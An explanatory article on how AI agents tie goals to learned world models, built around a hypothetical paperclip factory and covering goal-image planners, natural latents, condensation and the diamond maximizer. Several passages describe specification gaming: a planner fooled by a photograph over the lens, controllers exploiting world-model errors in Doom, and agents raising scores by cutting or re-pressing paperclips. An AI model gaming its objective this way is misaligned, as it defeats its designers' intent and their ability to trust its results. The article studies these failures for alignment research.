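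Hafner and colleagues also tried to keep the goal from distorting the predictions. The part of the network that receives the task cannot send information back to the part that predicts the video. They also trained the reward head on many recordings in which players succeeded, but trained the video predictions only on an ordinary sample of play. Otherwise, the model might have learned to overestimate how often players succeed.

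### Distance to a goal image

V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward. Instead, a person gives it a picture of the finished task, and its encoder converts the picture into a state. The planner then looks for movements that minimise

cost = the L1 distance between the predicted state and the state of the goal picture

The developers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%, but for this task it also received two pictures of intermediate stages.

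In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used the same design with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained it on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only the final picture, their largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials on a real arm, lifted it in 50%, and picked and placed it in 27%.

In one simulated task, the robot pushes an object and returns to its starting pose, so only the object differs between the first and last pictures. None of the models succeeded until they had used about 10²² arithmetic operations in training. The cost function weights every patch of the image equally, so a small object has little effect on the cost. In the factory, a moving shadow could easily change the cost more than an extra paperclip.

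Other designs have improved the results. *D-JEPA* (2026) raised success on two physical robot tasks from 64% to 81% with V-JEPA 2-AC's planner. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, solved 86.1% of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2.

The goal is still a picture, however. The planner computes its cost from the model's state, but that state describes what the camera will show. If the goal picture shows 100 paperclips, taping a photograph of 100 paperclips over the lens would achieve a very low cost. Paperclips in room B do not reduce the cost. In practice this is observation-based utility, even though the planner calculates it inside a model.

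### A hand-built cost or a named variable

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with a separate cost module. One part, the intrinsic cost, is set by the designer and cannot be changed by the agent. The other part, a critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Both take the world model's state as input, so the utility is model-based. LeCun suggested costs for conditions such as excessive force and low energy, which a robot can measure with dedicated sensors. A designer who wanted a cost based on paperclips in room B would first have to find out which of the model's numbers represent them.

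This is much easier if the world model is a computer program, because its variables have names. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a large language model turn the rules of a game and records of past play into a Python program. The program calculates how each move changes the state, which moves are legal and when the game ends. A standard search algorithm then uses the program to plan.

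*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses programs with separate functions for rewards and observations. In the factory, the reward function could return the number of paperclips in both rooms, while the observation function would return only an image of room A. For games with hidden information, another function generates complete histories that fit what a player has seen. After the hum, about 80% of the generated histories should contain a working press, and the average count over many histories would again be about 7.2.

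In these games, the language model can take its concepts from written rules, but other systems have to rely more on experience. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, in which a language model writes the state representation, transition function and reward function. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) presents an agent that writes a Python model of an unfamiliar game, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it. Such a program might include a variable called "paperclips", but the name does not guarantee that the variable tracks actual paperclips.

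An agent may also be able to read the simulator's code. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave coding agents the source code of several games and control tasks, including the reward functions. They mainly used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, which wrote control programs that matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning and needed much less experience. An agent with this kind of access to the factory's code could plan with the true paperclip count.

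| Score | What the planner reads | What gives the score its meaning | Does a photograph over the lens raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward predictor | Model state | Labels from a simulator or from people | Depends on the training data and how the predictor generalises |
| Distance to a goal image | Model state that describes an image | Sensor data | Yes, if it resembles the goal image |
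| Hand-built cost | Model state | The designer's choice of variables | No, if those variables track paperclips |
| Variable in the agent's own program | Model state | The program's rules | No, if the program keeps paperclips and images separate |
| Variable in the simulator's code | The simulator's own records | The programmer's definition | No |

### Agents without a separate world model

Many agents are a single network that takes in observations and outputs actions, with no separate world model. The theorem on general agents from the first section applies to them too. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved it in *General agents contain world models* by showing how to extract a model from an agent's choices.

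The analysis assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal has up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and some goals let the agent choose between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

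The choices between two sequences reveal the agent's knowledge. Suppose the press is in full view, and an experimenter offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can push a red button and then needs more than k of the next 100 strokes to make a paperclip, or it can push a blue button and then needs k or fewer to do so. If each stroke works with probability 0.9, red is the better choice for k = 89, with a 58% chance of success. For k = 90, blue is better, with a 55% chance. An agent that switches from red to blue at this point has revealed that the probability is about 0.9, even if it has no component that anyone would call a model. In general, the error of the estimate is limited by

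|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.9, a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.045. Longer goals make the limit tighter.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average. But they also proved that nothing can be extracted from an agent that pursues goals only for the next step, because such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing the probabilities.

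*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments with hidden states and to agents that choose at random, although random choices make the extracted model less accurate.

The theorem doesn't show what goal an agent has when nobody gives it one, because the experimenter supplies the goals and the procedure returns only transition probabilities. A paperclip maker and a staple maker could therefore yield the same model. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a different problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, which usually takes the world model as given. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved that a model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Because the experimenter defines the states, the extracted model also doesn't show how the agent's network represents a paperclip.

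### How planners exploit prediction errors

A planner considers many actions that never occurred in its training data, and its predictions for those actions may be badly wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, saw the consequences in a scenario based on the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs from monsters across the room, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on games played with random moves, trained a controller entirely inside that model, then moved the controller to the real game. A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

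| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which score 210. *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did. In early experiments, a controller also found a way of moving that made fireballs disappear as they formed. A higher temperature made such tricks harder to find, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn.

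An agent with model-based utility can still be misled by errors in its model. It has no motive to deceive itself, but its search picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and that score may be high because of a prediction error. Suppose the factory agent correctly predicts 7.2 paperclips from ten ordinary strokes. It also considers strange plans, such as sending the press dozens of commands at once, which would actually make nothing. Its predictions for these plans are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of three paperclips. Each strange plan then has a 0.8% chance of looking better than the ordinary one. The agent has an 8% chance of choosing a strange plan if it considers ten of them, and a 56% chance if it considers 100. With 1,000, it is almost certain to choose one.

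*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. A model can be inaccurate without being exploitable. If the agent's model gives each stroke a 0.9 chance of working when the true chance is 0.5, the agent expects nine paperclips from ten strokes but gets five on average. That is still more than the four it would get from the hand tool, so the error does no harm. But if the agent can also use the spare press, which makes six, the error leads it to the wrong choice.

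The paper proves that, if the set of policies is large enough, no simplified model can treat some policies as equally good without reversing the ranking of others, except in trivial cases such as a model that rates all policies the same. A nontrivial model that avoids reversals may not exist for a finite set of policies either. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the reversals stay below a chosen size.

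Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the problem in recent planners that use goal images. In one task, where the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, they carried out the planner's current plan after each round of search. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds but fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted distance was about as small for plans that failed as for plans that worked, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

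Their remedy checks whether a plan's movements match the states predicted for it. A small additional network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the movement that would lead from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the planned movement, the plan gets a worse score. On the task with the door, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added little to the planning time. Restricting the planner to movements within the range of the training data raised the rate only to 52%, and lowered success on two other tasks. Replanning after carrying out part of a plan limits the damage from a bad prediction, but the check still helps. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, it raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

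*CriticJEPA* (2026) instead reduces the amount of searching. It uses the world model mainly to evaluate plans from other sources, and makes only short corrections to them.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that a world model written in code can also be inadequate for planning, even if it passes a test of its predictions on random games, because random play may rarely involve a rule that matters a lot to a good player.

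### Keeping track of objects out of view

Even without a planner searching for errors, a paperclip count will be wrong if the model loses track of paperclips that the camera can't see. Ha and Schmidhuber's model did not reliably reproduce the number of monsters across the room. Dreamer 4's model stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in a player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

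In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested the predictor from V-JEPA 2's original video training. They showed it computer-generated scenes with a ball, then hid the part of the image that contained the ball. They compared the predictor's output for the hidden part with the encoder's descriptions of two versions of the scene, one with the ball and one without it. If the output was closer to the version with the ball, they counted the ball as present.

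When the ball was moving, a medium-sized version of the model counted it as present in 92% of scenes at first and in none about a quarter of a second later. It did better with a stationary ball, averaging 41% from half a second onwards, but copying the last visible image would have scored at least 97%. When a box closed over the ball, a separate test found the ball in 2% of the predictor's outputs after half a second and in none after that.

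For the full 3.5 seconds of the test, the encoder's state still contained enough information to tell what was in the box, so the failure was in the predictor. The predictor's output also retained some trace of the moving ball, but not enough to change the result of the comparison. The results depended on how much of the rest of the image was visible. With most of it hidden, the same version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, which has a different predictor.

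A planner that counted paperclips with such a model would treat closing a box of paperclips the same as destroying them. It might leave every paperclip spread out in front of the camera, and it would have no reason to run a press in room B.

Further training can change what the predictor retains. After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with containers, it counted the ball as present in every test scene with a closed box, up from 5%. Training on natural video with a different way of hiding parts of the image also helped, but the predictor then tended to place a hidden moving ball where it had last been visible. A model that makes this error might count the paperclips on a conveyor correctly but get their location wrong.

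Existing benchmarks may not detect these differences. Training with containers raised the model's accuracy on IntPhys, a standard test of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without containers raised it too. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training examples and a more specialised test with 300 questions, which they used to compare 14 video generators.

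A world model written in code can store a record of what is in a closed box indefinitely, because a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. This is an advantage only if the program covers everything that can happen to the box. If the box holds nine paperclips and they all fall out through a hole in the bottom, a program with no rule for holes will still have the count at nine.

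## How compression puts objects into a model

A neural network trained only to predict video may learn to represent separate paperclips, because a description of the video in terms of objects is often much shorter than one without them.

### Three descriptions of one image

Suppose a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels shows 30 paperclips on a tray. The paperclips don't touch, and each covers 20 pixels, so 600 of the 10,000 pixels are black. The simplest description stores one bit for each pixel, or 10,000 bits in total.

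A shorter description makes use of the fact that only 6% of the pixels are black. In the best possible code, an event with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, so a black pixel costs 4.06 bits and a white one only 0.089. The average is

0.06 × 4.06 + 0.94 × 0.089 = 0.327 bits per pixel

which comes to about 3,270 bits for the image. There are no paperclips in this description. It would be just as long if the 600 black pixels were scattered at random.

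The third description stores the shape of a paperclip once, in 100 bits, and then lists 30 placements. Each placement takes 16 bits: seven for the row, seven for the column and two to pick one of four orientations. A routine that draws the shape at each placement takes, say, another 500 bits.

| Description | Length in bits | Does it contain paperclips? |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per pixel | 10,000 | No |
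| Pixels coded by frequency | about 3,270 | No |
| Shape, placements and drawing routine | 100 + 480 + 500 = 1,080 | Yes, as 30 entries in a list |

Anyone who can read the third description can read off the number 30.

Statisticians call the principle behind this comparison minimum description length. It favours the model with the smallest

total length = length of the model + length of the data when encoded with that model

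In the third description, the shape and the drawing routine are the model, and the placements are the encoded data. Hibbard's agent chooses its program by the same principle, because its rule amounts to minimising the combined length of the model and the encoded data. The model's length has to count, as Demski (2025) illustrates in *Condensation* with the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed file of Wikipedia text. If the size of the decompression program didn't count, the program could contain the whole text and the compressed file could shrink to nothing.

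The object code needs 600 bits for the shape and the routine however many paperclips there are, so it is shorter than the pixel code only if the image contains enough of them. With three paperclips, the pixel code takes about 530 bits, not counting its decoder, and the object code takes 648. With four, the pixel code takes 672 bits and the object code takes 664, and the difference grows with each additional paperclip. An agent that sees many images can use the same 600 bits for all of them.

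However, the shortest code doesn't have to contain a readable list. A list puts the paperclips in some order, which has no effect on the image. Thirty paperclips can be ordered in 30! ways, so the list wastes log₂(30!), or about 108 bits. A shorter code could number every possible set of 30 placements and store only the number of the right set, which takes about 372 bits instead of 480. The routine for decoding that number would be longer, but the saving grows with the number of paperclips and reaches about 8,500 bits for a thousand. No part of the stored number represents any one paperclip, and moving a single paperclip could change every digit.

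*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al., 2025) studies how to get a neural network that compresses images to keep different objects in different parts of its code. Its theory suggests penalising the network for how much information the code holds and for letting the parts of the code interact when it redraws the image. On artificial images of several objects, a network trained this way separated the objects about as well as networks with more explicit built-in assumptions about objects.

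A model under pressure to compress therefore benefits from using the similarity between paperclips, but it may still not have a separate, countable part for each one. Two recent theories are attempts to work out which extra conditions would make different agents divide up the world in the same way.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has argued for several years that many concepts are not arbitrary. His hypothesis, as described on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, is that for most physical systems a small summary contains all the information that matters far away, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use about the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and would matter to most other animals nearby, while the movements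 of the cat's individual hairs make no predictable difference to the mouse. If the hypothesis holds for paperclips, a machine that learns its own model might end up with roughly the same concept of a paperclip as its designer.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in its model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

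mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone

Mediation means that, once the agent knows Λ, it can learn nothing more about either part from the other, so Λ includes everything the parts have in common. Redundancy means that Λ includes nothing else. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature well, and given the temperature, the detailed motions of two distant portions are practically independent.

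The condition of the press in the factory satisfies mediation in many situations, but redundancy depends on what the agent observes. Before it observes anything, the agent gives even odds that the press works, which is an uncertainty of one bit. Different observations leave different amounts of that uncertainty:

| Observation | Average remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Listening once for a hum | 0.72 bits |
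| The result of one stroke | 0.24 bits |
| The results of two strokes | 0.04 bits |
| The results of ten strokes | less than 0.00000001 bits |

The condition of the press is very nearly a natural latent over two batches of ten strokes, but not over two occasions of listening, because hearing one hum leaves most of the uncertainty about the condition unresolved.

Suppose a human inspector and the paperclip maker have different models that make the same predictions about two batches of strokes. Each model contains a latent that satisfies mediation, but the latents may otherwise be completely different. The inspector wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of the machine's, whatever the machine's latent is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

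If the inspector's latent is natural, she can work it out from either batch, so it is information that the batches share. The machine's latent satisfies mediation, so it contains everything the batches share, including her latent. For the converse, assume that her latent is a function of any latent the machine might use that satisfies mediation. The machine might use the whole first batch as its latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows the first batch learns nothing new about the second by looking at the first again. The inspector's latent must therefore be a function of the first batch. By the same reasoning it must be a function of the second, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

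The result survives if the conditions hold only approximately:

uncertainty about the inspector's latent, given the machine's ≤ m + 2r

Here m measures how far the two parts are from being independent given the machine's latent, and r is the uncertainty that one part leaves about the inspector's latent. With batches of two strokes and m = 0, the limit is 0.08 bits, so the machine's latent almost determines whether the press works. With a single hum on each occasion, the limit is 1.44 bits, which is useless because the uncertainty about whether the press works can't exceed one bit. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

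The same mathematics applies to the number of paperclips. Suppose the two parts are images of a tray before and after somebody shakes it thoroughly, and the agent already knows what a paperclip looks like. The agent can count the paperclips in either image, and once it knows the number, the old positions tell it nothing about the new ones. The number is therefore a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern, in which some quantity stays fixed while everything else is scrambled. But if the two parts are the left and right halves of the tray, the total is not a natural latent, because the agent can't work it out from the left half alone. An agent that didn't yet know the shape of a paperclip could learn it from either half, so the shape might be a natural latent there.

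Some systems have no useful natural latent, and natural latents tolerate approximation only up to a point. In a note accompanying *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a proof that a strict natural latent exists wherever a looser kind does, after finding a fatal flaw in it. They had also shown, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), that two agents who make approximately the same predictions can have very different natural latents. In their example, a cable carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the bits arrive unchanged, and the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50). The first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second's is empty, even though about 50 bits of evidence, very few compared with a million, would persuade either agent of the other's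 view.

One way of constructing natural latents partly fixes this. The two agents in the example still have very different latents, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the cable. Wentworth and Lorell proved a similar limit for other cases, though it gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, starts from the questions a model has to answer. Demski explains it with an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk hears all of a visitor's questions, then fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. It does not count shelf space or the clerk's thinking time.

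Suppose the questions are about five photographs, each showing one paperclip. The paperclips all have the same shape and orientation. The shape takes 100 bits to describe, and each position takes 14. Assume that no code can shorten these descriptions and that the clerk already knows how to draw.

| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one photograph | For two | For all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 170 | 170 | 170 |
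| Five notebooks, each with the shape and one position | 114 | 228 | 570 |
| One notebook with the shape, five with a position each | 114 | 128 | 170 |

No arrangement could do better than the last one for any set of questions. Claude Shannon's information theory sets a minimum for the average number of bits that a set of answers requires. Here, the minimum for two photographs is one shape and two positions, or 128 bits. Eisenstat calls an arrangement that reaches the minimum for every set of questions a perfect condensation.

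A notebook that records an object's position is useless without the one that records its shape. The scoring rule allows for this because the clerk always fetches the shape notebook too. Similarly, Demski points out that a notebook on fluid mechanics can rely on a separate one on differential equations, which a notebook on population dynamics also needs.

Plain compression counts only the last column of the table, where one big notebook does as well as six organised ones. Condensation also counts how much must be read to answer only some of the questions, so giving the shape its own notebook improves the score. This depends on visitors asking about more than one photograph, because if each visitor asked about only one, five self-contained notebooks would score just as well.

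Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, calls this property local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question. He illustrates it with a weather record. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the best code writes them as 0, 10 and 11, so each day has its own symbols. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, each day contains 1.585 bits of information. A single day can't be written in 1.585 binary digits, so the best code has to encode several days together, and finding out the weather on one day means decoding other days too.

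Eisenstat's agreement result is that two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond. They correspond in bundles, where a bundle is a notebook together with all the notebooks that have at least the same tags. The bundle for the third photograph consists of its position and the shape. The contents of a bundle in one condensation determine the contents of the matching bundle in the other, even if the two condensations divide the information somewhat differently within the bundle.

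Real models will rarely be perfect, so Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, uses a weaker condition, which he calls almost perfect condensation. Among other things, each latent should be recoverable from any large enough share of the answers it contributes to. His example uses dice with different unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of the rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the biases, plus a separate latent for the luck in each observation.

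If the latents in each model also contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations, the two models' latents should match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down by chance. Two agents might summarise the same walk by its positions at different moments. Their latents do not match one to one, but a few of one agent's positions give a good estimate of any of the other's.

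### What the two theories assume

| | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents have to share | Predictions about the same parts of the world | The same questions, with the same probabilities for the answers |
| What the theory looks for | One latent that all the parts share | Many latents, each with its own set of questions |
| Information found in one part only | Left out | Kept in a notebook of its own |
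| Main requirement | Mediation and redundancy | A score close to the minimum for every set of questions |

The two theories are closely related. A natural latent can be turned into a simple condensation, with one notebook for the latent and a separate notebook for whatever remains of each part. A perfect condensation also has a form of redundancy, because any one of the answers that a notebook contributes to is enough to work out the notebook's contents, just as any one photograph in the example is enough to work out the shape.

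Condensation's advantage for a paperclip maker is that one model covers both the shape and the individual paperclips. But it makes unusual assumptions about how an agent retrieves information. Demski considers it artificial that the agent must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and notes that the theory ignores the amount of computation required. Some sets of questions also have no perfect condensation, or even an approximately perfect one.

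Another version of the theory uses actual strings of bits instead of probabilities, but it has a flaw. A single coin flip takes one bit to write down, however biased the coin is, so a notebook about the bias saves no bits unless a question covers several flips. Demski suggests using symbols that count as different lengths, so that a likely result takes less space to record than an unlikely one, but he has not fully worked this out.

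### Objections

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work two years before the 2025 theorem. They agreed that some ways of summarising the world are far better than others, but found gaps in the theory. One gap is that the results depend on the choice of variables. For example, suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of a fixed point. If the variables are the particles' positions, they share information, because knowing one tells you which side of the point the other is on. Physicists also describe such a system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the shared information can disappear in that description.

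Wentworth answers that physical influences are local, so the world has a preferred division into regions of space and time. This is fairly convincing for a factory, where the camera and the microphone are separate devices in particular places, but less so as a general rule, because the centre of mass is a sensible variable that belongs to no single region.

The review also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard it is to read a piece of information. Suppose the machine's latent is an encrypted count of the paperclips. The latent determines the number in theory, so it satisfies the theorem on translation, but no practical computation could recover the number. Wentworth accepted this criticism. Even when the theorem shows that a model contains a count, a designer may have no usable way to read it.

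Another complaint was that the early theorems concerned information that survives over infinite distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to somebody standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of everyday objects needs results for ordinary distances. The 2025 theorem partly meets this need because it applies to any two parts of the world and includes a limit on the error.

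Chan, Lang and Jenner also saw no proof that natural concepts are separate from one another. One agent could track a gear's speed and temperature, while another tracked only one of the infinitely many weighted sums of the two. Condensation partly answers this. If some questions depend only on the speed and others only on the temperature, a notebook that mixes them makes the clerk fetch irrelevant information. But if every question depends on the same weighted sum, the notebooks only have to contain that sum.

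*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that the literature reuses a few examples, such as gases, dogs and trees, and connects them to the mathematics too loosely. It proposes a more varied set, including oranges, monogamy and consciousness, and asks for a clearer distinction between a category, such as balls, and an individual, such as a ball named Bluey. Supporters of condensation largely agree that more examples are needed. Eisenstat calls for ones less artificial than his dice, and Demski recommends working many more cases to see whether the best latents are the ones that people find meaningful. Neither theory has yet produced a detailed derivation of an everyday object like a paperclip from realistic camera data.

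*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) raises a further objection to the claim that different minds will converge, which is that useful concepts depend on who is using them. A scrap dealer who buys metal by weight needs to know only the total weight of the tray. If the paperclips vary in weight, the dealer's model doesn't need to include their number. A shopkeeper who sells paperclips in boxes of 100 needs the number and can ignore the weight. Both could have perfect condensations, but the agreement result would not apply to them because they started from different questions.

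According to Demski, Eisenstat is wary of the idea that there is one correct way to represent the world, and is more interested in what different agents have in common. What a model represents depends on the questions it has to answer, and the designer of a paperclip maker could use this. Training the machine to predict how many boxes the paperclips will fill, as well as how much they weigh, would make it useful for the machine to represent their number. The designer would still have to guess which questions are enough, and the machine might reorganise its model if it later had to answer different ones.

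### Models at several levels of detail

A one-gram paperclip contains about 10²² atoms. An agent inside the factory could not track them all and must therefore leave out almost everything. How much it can leave out depends on the decision it is making, so it needs more than one level of detail.

| Level | What it stores about a tray of 30 paperclips | A use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10,000 bits | Predicting the next camera image |
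| Objects | 30 placements, 480 bits | Choosing where a gripper should close |
| Count | One number, 5 bits | Deciding how many strokes to order |

Compression reduces the work of planning even more than it reduces memory use. Ten strokes of the press can produce 11 possible counts, from zero to ten paperclips, while the list of objects for a single tray has 2^480 possible values. An agent that planned production by simulating the final position of every paperclip would do an enormous amount of computation that didn't affect its decision.

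A coarse level, such as the number of paperclips, works by itself if predicting the future count from the current count gives the same answer as predicting what will happen to every paperclip and then counting them. The two predictions agree for strokes of a working press, because the chance of making another paperclip does not depend on where the earlier ones are lying. They disagree if a paperclip near the edge of the tray is about to fall into a furnace. To predict that loss, the agent has to go back to the level of objects.

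Chan, Lang and Jenner describe the same arrangement in a computer. An engineer can ignore the individual electrons in a chip and consider only voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit. Each step discards nearly all the detail, but what remains is still enough to predict the chip's behaviour most of the time. A good set of levels includes a way to notice exceptions, such as an overheated chip that no longer follows its circuit diagram.

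It is unclear how sharply the levels separate in general. Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's rough position and outline and smaller latents for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, an agent can work out the rough outline without looking at a particular branch. But if a single branch makes up a large part of the outline, information about the branch overlaps with information about the tree, and the strongest agreement results no longer apply. Paperclips on a tray are an easier case, since they are about the same size as each other and much smaller than the tray.

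A utility function that reads from several levels must not count the same thing twice. If nine paperclips are in a box, the model might represent them once as nine objects and again as the contents of the box. Adding the two counts would give 18, and the agent could raise its score by putting paperclips into boxes.

### From objects to a count

To count paperclips, a model needs a rule for what makes something one paperclip. Several rules give the right answer for the image of the tray, as long as the paperclips are whole and separate.

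| Counting rule | 30 separate paperclips | Two of them touch | Somebody cuts all 30 in half and spreads out the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connected black patches | 30 | 29 | 60 |
| Number of black pixels divided by 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Number of matches to the full shape | 30 | 30, if the matching tolerates contact | 0 |

An agent that maximised the number of patches would cut up paperclips. One that maximised the number of black pixels would score just as well with loose wire, because that rule measures the amount of material rather than the number of items. Matching the full shape comes closest to what the designer wants, but someone has to decide how bent a paperclip can be and still match. The shorter code for the image doesn't settle this, because it might describe a bent paperclip as the standard shape plus a correction or as a separate shape, whichever takes fewer bits.

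To count paperclips, the agent matches objects to the shape it has learned for the category and lists each individual paperclip. A model that had learned only the category could recognise a paperclip in every image but could not determine how many there were.

The model must also recognise the same paperclip when it appears again over time, and compression helps with this too. If one paperclip moves between two images of the tray and the other 29 stay where they are, a new list of placements takes 480 bits. Storing only which paperclip moved (5 bits) and its new placement (16 bits) takes 21. A model that uses this shorter code treats the paperclips in the two images as the same 30 objects. If a conveyor carries the whole tray along, a single movement describes all the paperclips, so movement alone gives no reason to treat them as separate, though their repeated shape still does.

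Tracking individual objects is harder than tracking their total. If somebody shakes a tray of 30 identical paperclips while the lens is covered, an agent cannot tell afterwards which is which, but it can still be sure there are 30 because shaking doesn't change their number. The agent needs to track individuals mainly when it never sees all of them at once. Suppose the camera shows nine paperclips in the morning and nine in the afternoon, and the conveyor may have brought the same nine round again. If there are no others out of view, the factory contains either nine or 18 paperclips. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected number is 13.5. A scratch on one of the paperclips would settle the question, so a detail that doesn't affect whether something is a paperclip can still matter for the count.

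The goal also affects how much the agent must track. LessWrong's definition counts each paperclip once for every second it lasts, so the agent only has to know how many there are at each moment. A goal of making as many paperclips as possible requires a record of where each one came from. Without that record, an agent could melt down ten paperclips every hour, press the same metal into ten more, and add ten to its score each time, while the number in the factory stayed the same.

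## Finding the paperclips inside a learned model

A model can track the paperclips in the factory perfectly even if nobody knows which of its numbers is the count. Binding means connecting a term in the utility function, such as "paperclip", to a structure in the model. The designer has to do this, or write a procedure that does, before the finished model exists.

### The diamond maximizer

One problem with paperclips is that people can disagree about whether a badly bent one counts. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) avoids this problem with a goal that has an exact physical definition. The task is to describe a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if run on a large enough computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Utility is the total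 time carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

The definition has small flaws. In neopentane, a gas with five carbon atoms in each molecule, the central atom has four carbon neighbours and therefore counts as diamond. But only one carbon atom in five qualifies, compared with nearly all the atoms in a large diamond, so the agent would still make diamonds. Yudkowsky accepts any exact definition as long as whatever scores highest is something people would call diamond.

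Yudkowsky also proposed a simpler version, the unreflective diamond maximizer. It has unlimited computing power, sits outside the world it acts on, and doesn't have to deal with other agents that can predict it. He thought it plausible that the main remaining difficulty was ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of things and states it treats as existing, and ontology identification means finding which of these a goal refers to. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

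*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the reference site Arbital, distinguishes between a designer not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of and not knowing how the agent's model represents them. The programmer of the simulated factory has only the second problem, because they know exactly what a paperclip is but not where the agent's model stores the number of paperclips.

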